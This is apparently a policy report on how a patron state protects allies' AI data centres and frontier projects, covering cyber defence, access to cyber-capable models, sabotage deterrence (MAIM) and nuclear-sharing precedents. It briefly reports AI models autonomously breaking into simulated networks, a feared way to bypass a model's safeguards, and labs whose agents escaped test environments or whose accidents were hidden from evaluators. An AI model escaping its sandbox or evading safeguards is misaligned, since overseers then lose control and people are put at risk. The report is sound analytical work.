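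The patron benefits from these missions too. Brigadier General Reid Novotny said the whole point was to learn something on a partner's network and use it to protect American ones, according to GovCIO Media's *Cyber Command Finishes its First 'Hunt Forward' Operation in Latin America*. A host might reasonably worry about what else the visiting team will learn. In 2013 Germany, a close ally, discovered that American intelligence had apparently been monitoring Chancellor Merkel's phone.

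Cyber Command carried out more than two dozen hunts in 2025, according to Rudd, compared with 22 in 2023. He also told senators that his force meets its readiness standards but is too small for the threat. Two dozen visits a year can't protect every allied site, and an intruder who stays hidden for five years can outlast a team that leaves after three months. Rudd didn't mention commercial data centres when he described the missions. A hunt in one would need consent from both the company and the host country, so it would be wise to obtain both before an emergency.

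**Common standards.** The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security data centre standards for military and intelligence work, but nobody had produced them by June 2026, according to the American Security Project. For now, the two sides have to write the security standard into each contract. The contract should specify the attacker that the site must withstand, since a site that can keep out criminals may not be able to keep out a state.

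G42's removal of Huawei equipment dealt with only part of the risk from suppliers. American companies regularly buy circuit boards, the optical parts that connect servers, and liquid-cooling equipment from China. A few vendors with opaque supply chains make most of the power units and cooling controllers. A ban on Chinese parts would delay construction, so a buyer might do better to start by vetting the suppliers of parts that run software or accept remote updates.

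**Location checks on chips.** A server at a known place sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than about 200 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy.

Serial numbers in Chinese filings show restricted Nvidia chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the Nvidia affair, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026). Regular location checks could have revealed this to investigators much sooner. Like an inspector's visit, though, a location check doesn't show who is using the chip.

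### Who gets the strongest AI for defence

AI systems are now good enough at finding security flaws that access to them has become part of what a patron can offer its allies. In 2026 the makers of the strongest systems restricted access to them because the same skill helps attackers.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it to about 50 organisations. One of the first was Amazon Web Services, according to GARP, an association of risk managers. Iran had hit Amazon's Gulf sites five weeks earlier. An American operator can therefore get the best tools as soon as they exist, wherever its sites are, although Amazon hasn't said whether it used Mythos on its Gulf systems.

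Allies waited longer for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic planned to give British banks access within about two weeks of the launch, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). The Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions received access on 2 June, according to Jiji Press's *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026). They were among about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, all of which first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), does not list the countries, so it is unclear whether they included any Gulf state.

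Ten days later the US government showed how easily it could reverse this by ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic turned both off for everyone to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and said the flaws found by using it were minor. The order did not cover Mythos Preview, so Japan should have kept its access to that model.

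Even parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. After two weeks, the US government let Anthropic supply Mythos again to some "trusted" companies, all of them American, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

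OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels. Blue is for ordinary defensive work, and Red also allows users to test whether a flaw can be exploited. In September OpenAI promised to approve every verified US government body for Blue at half price, and to consider them for Red at the normal price. It had just pledged $1 billion in subsidised access and support worldwide, with partner countries to follow the United States "in the coming weeks", as quoted by Cyber Daily.

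On 17 November, about eleven weeks after the American announcement, OpenAI named some of the allies that have its cyber models: NATO's communications agency, the EU's cyber agency ENISA, and the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* gives no start dates or prices, and some of these agencies may have had access for months. It names no Gulf government or data centre operator.

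| User | Access | Wait after the first US users |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Mythos Preview, 7 April | None |
| British banks | Mythos Preview, planned for late April | About two weeks, if the plan held |
| Japanese government and financial institutions | Mythos Preview, 2 June | Eight weeks |
| NATO, ENISA, France, Germany and Poland | OpenAI's cyber models, announced by 17 November | Not published |
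| UK AI Security Institute | Early access to new models for testing | Often none |

Early results from using AI to find software flaws are encouraging. Poland's cyber emergency team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, and confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks it had already seen. A review of 27 software projects used several companies' models, and maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 suspected flaws they assessed. OpenAI is using these figures to promote its own product, but the Polish result would be hard to dismiss because the fixes stopped real attacks.

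Britain's AI Security Institute gets the most advanced models before launch so that it can test them, which tells the British government what attackers may soon be able to do. It found that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once it had got inside. In December the institute reported on a harder test, a simulated company that produces sensitive commercial research. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in just over five hours, although the test had taken five months to build, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. The simulated company had no human defenders, so a well-run AI laboratory should be harder to break into, but the institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

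Even this privileged access depends on Washington. The institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, but the June order, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for British officials.

### Whether to share more widely

Each new organisation with access adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 0.5% chance a year of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200, which is roughly the number Anthropic had after June.

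How much a leak matters depends on what the user holds. Customers normally reach these models over the internet, so a thief who steals a password can use the model only until the company notices and closes the account. A government that insists on running the model on its own isolated network needs the weights, and nobody can recall those once they are stolen. The users' findings are also worth stealing. Anthropic's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a few weeks, and the company says the slow part is now checking and fixing them. An organisation that finds flaws faster than it can fix them builds up a list of unfixed flaws that an attacker could use.

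Secrecy also does not last long. In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them behind attackers who use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Britain's prime minister told MPs that the national cyber centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

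The case for sharing the defensive level is stronger for allied sites. If a company keeps its best weights in five countries, leaving one of them without good tools puts the weights at risk, however well the other four protect their copies. The host's power and water companies should have access too, since an attacker can reach the cooling systems through them. The patron can limit the exploit-testing level to a few trusted teams, and it can provide both levels over the internet so that it can cut off a careless user.

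But the patron's power to cut off access is also a risk for the host. A ban on access by foreign nationals does the most harm at a site abroad, where they make up most of the staff. A host should ask for a notice period, and an exemption for named defenders at sites that hold American weights. Without these, the host would be unwise to rely on one American model for its security.

### Signs that the protection exists only on paper

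- The agreement requires "the highest security standards" but doesn't say which, or refers to a standard that nobody has written yet.

- The operator, the host's cyber agency and the patron each assume that one of the others would lead the response to an intrusion. Asking all three separately who can order a shutdown at three in the morning is a quick test.

- The site keeps its access records for 90 days. An intruder who stayed for ten months, as in Littleton, would have arrived long before the oldest record.

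- Nobody from outside has tried to break in, or the testers had to stay away from the cooling system and the contractors' accounts.

- The inspectors check the chip inventory against the operator's own spreadsheet and never ask the chips themselves where they are.

- A large site has reported no incidents in two years. It may have been lucky, but it is more likely that staff don't look very hard or have no duty to report what they find.

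- The owner has bought an AI system that finds flaws and hasn't hired anyone to fix them. The number of serious flaws still open after a month says more about the site's security than the number found.

- The staff have never restored a model from a clean copy. If they suspected that someone had tampered with the weights, they would have to choose between running a model they couldn't trust and shutting down without knowing how long it would take to come back.

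## Deciding whether to protect an ally's own frontier AI project

Air defences and network security would also help protect an ally's own frontier project from a rival trying to stop its progress. But the patron first has to decide whether it wants the project to survive.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known account of such an attack is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They are concerned about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that would far exceed people at nearly every mental task. A state that built ASI alone might develop weapons that cancelled its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and if it lost control of the ASI, every other country would be in danger too. They therefore expect great powers to threaten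 to sabotage any project that seems close to ASI, and they want governments to turn those threats into a stable arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War balance in which either side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But a nuclear power retaliates after an attack, while a state following MAIM sabotages a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this with the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. They also argue that the threat works even if nobody can identify the saboteur, since the developer loses its progress either way.

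MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) summarises a ladder of escalation that starts with covert sabotage and moves to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI.) Each step gives the developer a chance to stop before the next one. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds some nastier possibilities, such as hiring local criminals to cut a site's cables or assassinating leading researchers, and thinks China would be less likely to take more extreme actions.

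*Superintelligence Strategy* names an "intelligence recursion" as its clearest trigger for sabotage. In this scenario, a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human researchers. The first country to achieve this might turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival could close.

### The case against it

The first difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence that Wildeford and Delaney list in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while nobody can point to the day when AI research becomes fully automated. A developer could hand over a little more of the work to AI each month, and no single month would seem to justify a strike. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague lines can deter too. American generals have never said exactly how bad a cyberattack on the power grid must be to bring a nuclear response, and no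 rival has tested that threshold.

Wildeford and Delaney's biggest doubt about the threat is whether a state would carry it out, since sabotage could provoke retaliation or a wider war.

MIRI finds the plan circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to get inspections of each other's projects, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

The sabotage might also fail. Training teams watch their runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. MIRI describes tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese sides often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued, but more slowly. It admits that the sample is small.

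A group at the RAND Corporation made what may be the most damaging objection. As Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argued, a state that halts its project to avoid sabotage has lost the project anyway, which is about as bad as being sabotaged. Some invented figures show how much this demands of a saboteur. Suppose that finishing is worth 100 to the developer, that continuing costs 10, and that q is the chance that sabotage succeeds. The developer can expect this from continuing:

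(1 − q) × 100 − 10

Stopping is worth 0, so the developer should continue unless q is above 90%. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the developer continues, because it makes the developer spend money on protecting itself and may lead it to avoid the riskiest methods. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but a weaker case that MAIM can prevent one.

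Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the MAIM argument, with China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American ASI to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by six months or more, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these come to about 25%. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they suggest that MAIM is plausible, though unlikely.

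### An ally in the middle

Nearly all of this debate is about the United States and China. MIRI excludes cases in which a third country does the deterring from its analysis. Delaney notes that the same logic applies to any pair of rivals, and that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage others because it can't otherwise compete in AI. Neither considers what happens if another country protects the target.

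Some of the criticisms of MAIM are also weaker when the target is an ally. Sabotage with a 90% chance of success is hard to imagine against the United States, which has many large clusters. If American computing capacity grew as fast as recent chip sales, 2.5 times a year, losing half of it would set the country back about nine months. An ally might have only one cluster big enough for its project, and replacing it would take around 42 months in Germany. MAIM is therefore a more serious threat to an ally than to the superpowers it was designed for, and an ally is less able to strike back.

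The patron has to decide whether to treat sabotage of an ally's frontier AI project as an attack on itself. A missile strike on a data centre in Germany would fall under NATO's Article 5, but the treaties are much less helpful with covert sabotage, or with a partner such as the UAE. The national AI deterrence strategy that Gekker and colleagues recommend would not settle the question either. It would combine a detailed, mostly classified plan with a short public statement, and would commit Washington to responses such as sanctions, but only for hostile actions against the "U.S. AI ecosystem".

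The patron may share the rival's worry about the ally's project. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a country's own allies would be gravely concerned if it began an intelligence recursion, because a loss of control would threaten them as well. In an ordinary alliance, the patron and the ally fear the same enemy, but here the patron might fear the ally's project.

### The patron's four choices

The patron could protect the project by announcing that it would respond to sabotage as it would to an attack on its own laboratories, and by backing this up with intelligence and air defences. This would keep a second source of advanced AI within the alliance and show other allies that the guarantee covers new technology. But the patron would risk war over a project it doesn't run. The ally might also take more risks once it felt safe, which is the old problem of entrapment.

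Strong protection can alarm the rival too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says that a balance based on sabotage needs security good enough to keep advanced AI from terrorists but weak enough for states to see and damage each other's projects. If a patron made its ally's project impenetrable, the rival would not know what the project was doing and might be tempted to attack it with missiles.

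**The patron could absorb the ally's project into its own.** The ally's researchers and chips would join an American programme under American security rules, so an attack on the project would plainly be an attack on the United States. The ally would lose the independence that it probably started the project to gain. Washington would have to trust more foreigners with its secrets, and the rival would face one larger programme instead of two smaller ones. Barnett and Scher list how an American national project could bring in foreign ones as a question that still needs research. The 1958 Agreement between the United States and Britain is a less drastic model, since the British kept their own programme.

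**The patron can tolerate the project without protecting it.** It neither helps nor objects, and doesn't say how it would respond to an attack. This requires nothing of the patron at first, and is roughly how most allied AI companies are treated today. The problem arises in a crisis, when the rival tests whether the patron will defend the project and the ally finds out only then. It is also hard to leave a treaty ally's project unprotected, because the treaty already covers the ally's territory.

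The US could **press the ally to stop**, and its control over chip exports gives it strong leverage. Stopping the project would remove the rival's reason to attack it, along with any danger that the ally loses control of its AI. The ally would want something in return, most obviously guaranteed access to American models. That offer has been less convincing since June 2026, when the US government cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's newest models without notice.

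### What tips the decision

The project's size matters first because it determines whether the project needs protection at all. No state is likely to risk war to stop a model two years behind the leaders, so tolerating a small project is enough. The decision is harder when a project is close enough to the frontier to frighten a rival but concentrated in one or two places, where a single attack could end it.

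The more control the patron has over an ally's project, the more confidently it can vouch for that project. If American companies operate the cluster, or American inspectors can see what is running on it, Washington can credibly tell a rival that no recursive self-improvement is under way. Otherwise, it would be guaranteeing decisions that it might learn about only after they became public.

A bad safety record should count against protection even when the ally is close and the rival is hostile. If a laboratory has let its AI agents escape their test environment, or hidden accidents from outside evaluators, its project may endanger the patron's own population. The patron should then press the ally to pause the project. It could still warn the rival not to attack in the meantime, because recklessness does not necessarily justify a military strike.

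A rival's fear of the project may depend little on how capable the project is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that governments will reach different conclusions from the same evidence, because AI is harder to count than missiles and tests of its abilities are often unreliable. It adds that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. A highly public American guarantee for an ally's race could help to change that.

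*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) finds preventive war especially plausible when a country can't credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses ways for a leading state to reassure its rivals, including writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that a model follows and limiting which AI capabilities the hardware will allow. These measures are meant for the United States, but an ally could adopt them too, and a patron could make them a condition of protection.

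Researchers at RAND have also sought ways to make a rival less desperate. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) likewise stresses resilience. This reasoning is useful to a patron with nervous allies, because a country that expects to survive another's breakthrough has less reason to attack the laboratory responsible for it.

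### Nuclear programmes under threat

Governments have faced similar decisions about allies' nuclear weapons programmes. There are few such cases, and the countries involved in each had other disputes, so the cases are better evidence of what patrons can do than of what they usually do.

**China, 1963–64.** The United States was the rival worried about China's nuclear programme, and the Soviet Union was formally China's patron because their 1950 alliance was still in force. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study the following spring concluded that a Chinese bomb would not be dangerous enough to justify the political damage and military risk of a strike, and American intelligence wasn't sure where all the facilities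 were. Washington sounded out the Soviet ambassador in September 1964, but he treated a Chinese bomb as inevitable. China tested one on 16 October.

Moscow had quarrelled bitterly with Beijing and stopped helping its programme, but still would not approve an attack. American officials had wanted that approval enough to ask for it twice. A patron that does not intend to fight for a project can apparently still protect it a little by refusing to approve an attack on it.

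In 1969 China again faced a possible attack, this time from the Soviet Union. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March, and on 18 August a Soviet diplomat, Boris Davydov, asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. The United States had no diplomatic relations with China and no obligation to defend it, but Nixon had already told his advisers that letting China be smashed was against American interests. In September Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, said publicly that the United States "could not fail to be deeply concerned" by a massive breach of the peace.

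The Soviet Union didn't attack, and China agreed to border talks. Historians can't say how much Richardson's sentence affected either outcome. The sentence committed the United States to very little, and this is the closest of these cases to tolerating a project without protecting it.

**Iraq, 1979–81.** France sold Iraq a research reactor, Osirak, which Israel believed was meant for a bomb. In April 1979 saboteurs blew up reactor parts in a warehouse near Toulon, shortly before France was due to ship them. In June 1980 an Egyptian scientist working for Iraq was killed in his Paris hotel room. Many people suspect Israeli intelligence in both cases. On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed the reactor, killing ten Iraqis and a French technician.

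The escalation closely resembles MAIM's ladder, and the first two steps took place on French soil. France condemned the air strike and voted for a UN Security Council resolution against it, but didn't retaliate. Talks about rebuilding the reactor failed. Iraq meanwhile turned to a secret uranium enrichment programme, which was harder to find. An American company that supplies chips and engineers to an ally's project would be in France's position, and the company's presence would be poor evidence that Washington would fight.

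**West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan.** The United States pressed all three of these clients not to build nuclear weapons. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make them on its territory, but some of its leaders wanted to keep the option open. The United States raised the possibility of withdrawing troops and also gave West Germany a place in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. South Korea began its weapons programme after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops in 1971. In January 1976 it dropped its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, after American officials warned that the purchase would endanger loans for a power station and the wider security relationship. Taiwan had already lost its American defence treaty when, in 1988, a senior nuclear scientist working for the CIA fled to the United States with evidence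 of its weapons programme. The United States made Taiwan shut down the research reactor involved.

Pressure worked because all three depended on the United States for their security, and the first two got or kept an American nuclear guarantee. It failed with Pakistan. President Carter cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment plant, but Washington resumed it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, because it needed Pakistan's help. An ally that supplies something its patron badly wants, such as electricity for AI, might resist as successfully.

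### Where the parallel fails

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only five countries may have nuclear weapons, so any other member that builds one crosses a line that Wildeford and Delaney describe as quite clear and visible. No treaty defines which AI projects a country may not have. If the United States told South Korea to stop training a model, it would be asking its ally to give up something that American companies do every day.

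The physical evidence is also weaker. A plant for extracting plutonium has few other uses, whereas the same chips can train a dangerous model one month and run a bank's customer service the next. MIRI points out that a model can become considerably more capable after its main training, through further training or better software around it, and that even its developers can't reliably predict how capable it will be. Inspectors could count every chip in an ally's cluster and still not know how close the project was to the frontier.

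A patron may have less time to decide about an ally's AI project than Washington had with South Korea, whose plans took years and left months to argue about each one. Some people fear that an intelligence recursion could run its course in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years, but even then, a patron that waited for a warning before considering its four options would be late.

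In one way the patron is in a stronger position than it was in the 1970s, when France was willing to sell South Korea a nuclear reprocessing plant over American objections. France has no alternative to Nvidia's chips to sell today, and an ally that bought Chinese chips would have to accept slower machines and a much bigger quarrel with Washington.

### How close the allies are

Index scores change with every new model, so computing power is a better guide to how soon an ally could catch up. France's Mistral, the best-known independent developer, said it trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 newer and faster Nvidia chips that month. They expect the gigawatt-scale projects planned in France and Australia to match, at best, what industry leaders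 built years earlier.

In August 2025 South Korea chose five teams to compete to build a national model, and two months later Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and Korean companies. In June 2026 the country still had no known major concentration of AI chips in operation. Japan has subsidised its own developers since 2024, mostly to build models much smaller than the leading American ones.

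Britain's flagship public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. London's best AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company that holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. An attack on DeepMind would be partly an attack on Britain and partly an attack on Google.

The UAE will have far more chips than the others if Stargate UAE goes ahead, but American companies will operate many of them. K2 Think, a model that Abu Dhabi researchers released in September 2025, used a base model from China's Alibaba, the kind of link that Washington has been offering the UAE incentives to cut.

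None of these projects looks close enough to the frontier for a rival to risk a war over it, and tolerating them is sensible for now. Theft, a discovery that makes training much cheaper, or allies pooling their resources could change that. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes two paths for middle powers that are denied access to the strongest models, alignment or coordination, and coordination could lead to a joint project. The patron would have some warning, because a cluster that could support such a project takes two to four years to build.

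### A German cluster and a Russian warning

Suppose several European governments have jointly funded and finished a one-gigawatt training cluster in eastern Germany. Their laboratory is nearly level with the American companies and says it will hand most of its research to AI systems next spring. Moscow, which has nothing comparable, declares it will not accept this. Two fires then break out at substations serving the site, and the police can't prove who lit them. In a similar case in July 2024, a parcel caught fire at DHL's hub in Leipzig. Western officials blamed Russian military intelligence, and Moscow denied involvement.

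Washington has to decide whether to protect an ally's project. Under the threshold formula from the chapter on credibility, an attack is worthwhile when the attacker's gain exceeds the chance of retaliation (p) multiplied by the loss from retaliation. The gain here includes whatever Russia fears it would lose if the project survived. All the figures are invented, and the loss from retaliation is 100 in every row.

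| American choice | Russia's gain from a strike | Chance of retaliation (p) | What Russia expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerate, and rely on Article 5 | 60 | 40% | +20 |
| Protect without conditions, and the project speeds up | 80 | 70% | +10 |
| Protect, with inspections and a delay to automated research | 30 | 70% | −40 |
| Absorb into an American programme | 50 | 80% | −30 |
| Press the Europeans to stop | 5 | 40% | −35 |

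If Washington tolerates the project, Article 5 covers the building, but Moscow may doubt that Washington would go to war for a European rival to American AI companies. An unconditional promise to defend the project makes retaliation much more likely but still fails to deter a strike, because the Europeans feel safe enough to go faster, which frightens Russia more. Absorbing the project into an American one deters a strike, but the Europeans would have spent years and tens of billions of euros to become a branch of it. Stopping the project also deters a strike, but it infuriates the alliance and teaches Moscow that two fires were enough to end the project.

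Protection with conditions looks best here. It works mainly by reducing Russia's fear, and the same 70% chance of retaliation deters much more effectively when Russia is less afraid. The laboratory would delay fully automated research until outside evaluators were in place, and let American inspectors monitor the cluster. Washington would tell Moscow what the inspectors had found and say publicly how it would respond to further sabotage.

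The advantage is smaller against covert attacks. If Russia thought it had an even chance of staying anonymous, the chance of retaliation would halve, and absorption would no longer deter it. Conditional protection would still deter it, but only narrowly (30 − 35 = −5), so the Germans would need spare transformers and guarded substations as well as a promise of protection.

The delay could look like giving in to arson. Delaney suggests that a government that slows down under such pressure could say it was acting on its own safety concerns. The Europeans would be more believable if they had published their safety conditions before the first fire, which is a good reason to write them into the project's founding agreement.

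If the Europeans refused any conditions, Washington should keep its treaty promise to defend them against a missile attack, but give the project no further help and hold back the next delivery of chips. The Europeans might then ask France and Britain, which have nuclear weapons, to protect the project instead. Moscow would have to decide whether to believe a French promise to protect a data centre in Germany, and Washington would have lost most of its say over a project that could still lead to a war involving American troops.

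## Sharing frontier AI with a privileged ally: the 1958 US–UK precedent

A patron that wants a say in an ally's frontier project can also offer to share its own work. The United States did this in 1958, when it began passing nuclear weapon designs to Britain, which was already building its own bombs. The arrangement still operates, and it shows what an ally could gain from a similar deal on AI and what such a deal would leave out.

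### How Britain got in

Britain's atomic weapons project, Tube Alloys, became part of the American Manhattan Project in 1943, under the secret Quebec Agreement between Churchill and Roosevelt. A year later the two leaders agreed to keep cooperating after the war. Roosevelt then died, and the promise did not bind his successor. When British officials raised it in June 1945, the Americans could not find their copy.

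The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most of the cooperation by banning the sharing of secret nuclear data with any other country. Congress passed the act without knowing about the Quebec Agreement. Members were still debating it when Canadian and British investigators exposed Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, as a Soviet spy.

Britain restarted its own programme. In 1949 the United States offered to set aside American bombs for British use if Britain cut that programme back. Britain refused because it thought a first-class power should not depend on others for such weapons. It proposed a compromise, but this failed in 1950, partly because another spy, Klaus Fuchs, was arrested. Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952. Four weeks later the Americans tested a far more powerful hydrogen device, and Congress again saw little to gain from sharing.

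A narrow agreement followed in 1955, covering information for defence plans, training and the assessment of enemies (UK Government, 1955). Eisenhower offered submarine reactor technology in 1956, but withdrew the offer after members of Congress objected, with an election approaching.

Two events in late 1957 changed the politics. On 4 October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, convincing many Americans that they were falling behind. On 8 November Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb. Between the two, Eisenhower met Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, and promised to ask Congress to change the law so that scientists from Britain, the United States and "other friendly countries" could work together (Hansard, 1957). The New York Times reported that the administration expected a stiff battle but would fight it "with the indirect assistance of the Soviet sputnik" (archived in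 Papers Past).

Macmillan feared that the October 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, in northern England, would make British expertise look poor, and he had spare copies of the official report destroyed. An ally that wants access to a patron's secrets has a reason to hide its accidents, and an AI agreement would have to allow for that.

Congress passed the new law on 30 June 1958, and the two governments signed the Agreement on 3 July. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, had called the amendments satisfactory, "though not quite what we had wanted", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The administration had asked for freedom to cooperate more widely with its NATO allies, but Congress added a condition that only Britain met.

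### What the law and the Agreement allowed

American law starts from a ban. Under the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission*, officials may not exchange secret nuclear data with another country unless the law makes an exception. The 1958 exception for weapon designs, in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, has four conditions:

- The ally has made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons.
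- It needs the information to improve its ability to design or make them.
- It contributes substantially to the common defence.
- The president has decided that sharing will promote American security without "unreasonable risk".

The code doesn't define "substantial progress". The congressional committee responsible for the wording explained that the ally had to be able to make a variety of weapons in its own laboratories and factories, and that theory and a few tests were not enough. Britain met this standard in 1958. The condition also limited the spread of nuclear weapons, since the United States could help only a country that already had them.

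The Agreement, published by the UK Government as *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958), turned these conditions into duties for both sides. The two governments decided jointly what to exchange on defence plans, training, enemy capabilities, delivery systems and military reactors. For weapon designs, the government that held the secret consulted the other but made the decision itself.

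The agreement covered equipment as well as information. The United States would authorise a private company to sell Britain one complete submarine nuclear propulsion plant, and would itself sell Britain fuel for ten years. The plant, made by Westinghouse, went into HMS *Dreadnought*, Britain's first nuclear submarine. Article V ruled out any transfer of atomic weapons.

Neither side could pass the other's secrets to a third country without permission, unless the owner had already given that country the same information. Each could also specify which categories of people could see its material. Security standards could never fall below those in force when the Agreement took effect. If British government scientists invented something using American secrets, the US government got the American patent rights.

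Either government could leave the information-sharing article on a year's notice, though only after ten years or at the end of any five-year period after that. Ending the rest of the Agreement required both governments' consent. But neither government had to share anything if it judged that doing so would create an unreasonable risk, so Washington could stop sharing secrets without leaving the article.

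### Components, working groups and Polaris

In May 1959 the two governments amended the Agreement so that Britain could buy parts of atomic weapons "other than the actual warheads". Macmillan told Parliament that nuclear materials could now move in both directions (Hansard, *Atomic energy anglo american agreement*). Between 1960 and 1979 Britain sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium and received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium.

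Much of the exchange happens in joint working groups, where scientists from the two countries meet to discuss particular subjects. Hansard's *Mutual defence agreement* calls the groups the "focal points" for technical exchange and lists topics such as warhead physics, nuclear materials and computing. Hansard's *Joint working groups* records 226 meetings connected with the groups in 1998, 148 of them in the United States. Staff from the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia attended a meeting at Aldermaston, Britain's warhead centre, in October 2000.

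Britain also needed a way to deliver its warheads. It gave up its own ballistic missile, Blue Streak, in 1960 and planned to buy Skybolt, an American missile launched from bombers. In late 1962 the Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt because the United States no longer needed it. Britain had no replacement, so the cancellation threatened both its deterrent and Macmillan's standing at home.

Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau that December and persuaded him to sell Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. The Polaris Sales Agreement followed in April 1963. Britain built the submarines and warheads, and agreed to assign the force to NATO except when its supreme national interests were at stake. Polaris was a better missile than Skybolt, but it left Britain dependent on another American programme. Britain's Trident submarines still carry American missiles.

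The provision for moving materials and parts used to expire unless the two governments renewed it, most recently every ten years. The 2024 amendment removed the expiry date. It came into force on 14 November 2024 and made the whole Agreement permanent, according to a minister's written answer, Pollard's *USA* (2025). The amendment also lets Britain send naval reactor technology to the United States, though British officials said they had no plan to do so. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* adds that the parties will settle disagreements only by consultation, so Britain can't take the United States to a court or tribunal for withholding something.

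The change also ended Parliament's regular chance to examine the Agreement. In the International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024), a British official called some of the amendments "housekeeping" but withdrew the word after peers objected to losing their review. Twenty-seven MPs signed a Commons motion making the same complaint, the UK Parliament's *Mutual Defence Agreement* (2024).

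### What Britain gained, and what it didn't

Britain benefited quickly. At a meeting in August 1958, American scientists described nine of their weapon designs and the British described seven of theirs. After a second meeting in September, one British scientist estimated that his side had gained two years of knowledge. A British bomb using an adapted American warhead cost £500,000, compared with £1.2 million for the version it replaced.

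Washington also gained, but less than Britain did. An official told the Lords committee that the "net effect" was an American subsidy to Britain, though he couldn't put a figure on it. He thought the main benefit to Washington was a second community of experts who could bring fresh ideas to shared problems. American weapons scientists have few other people they can consult.

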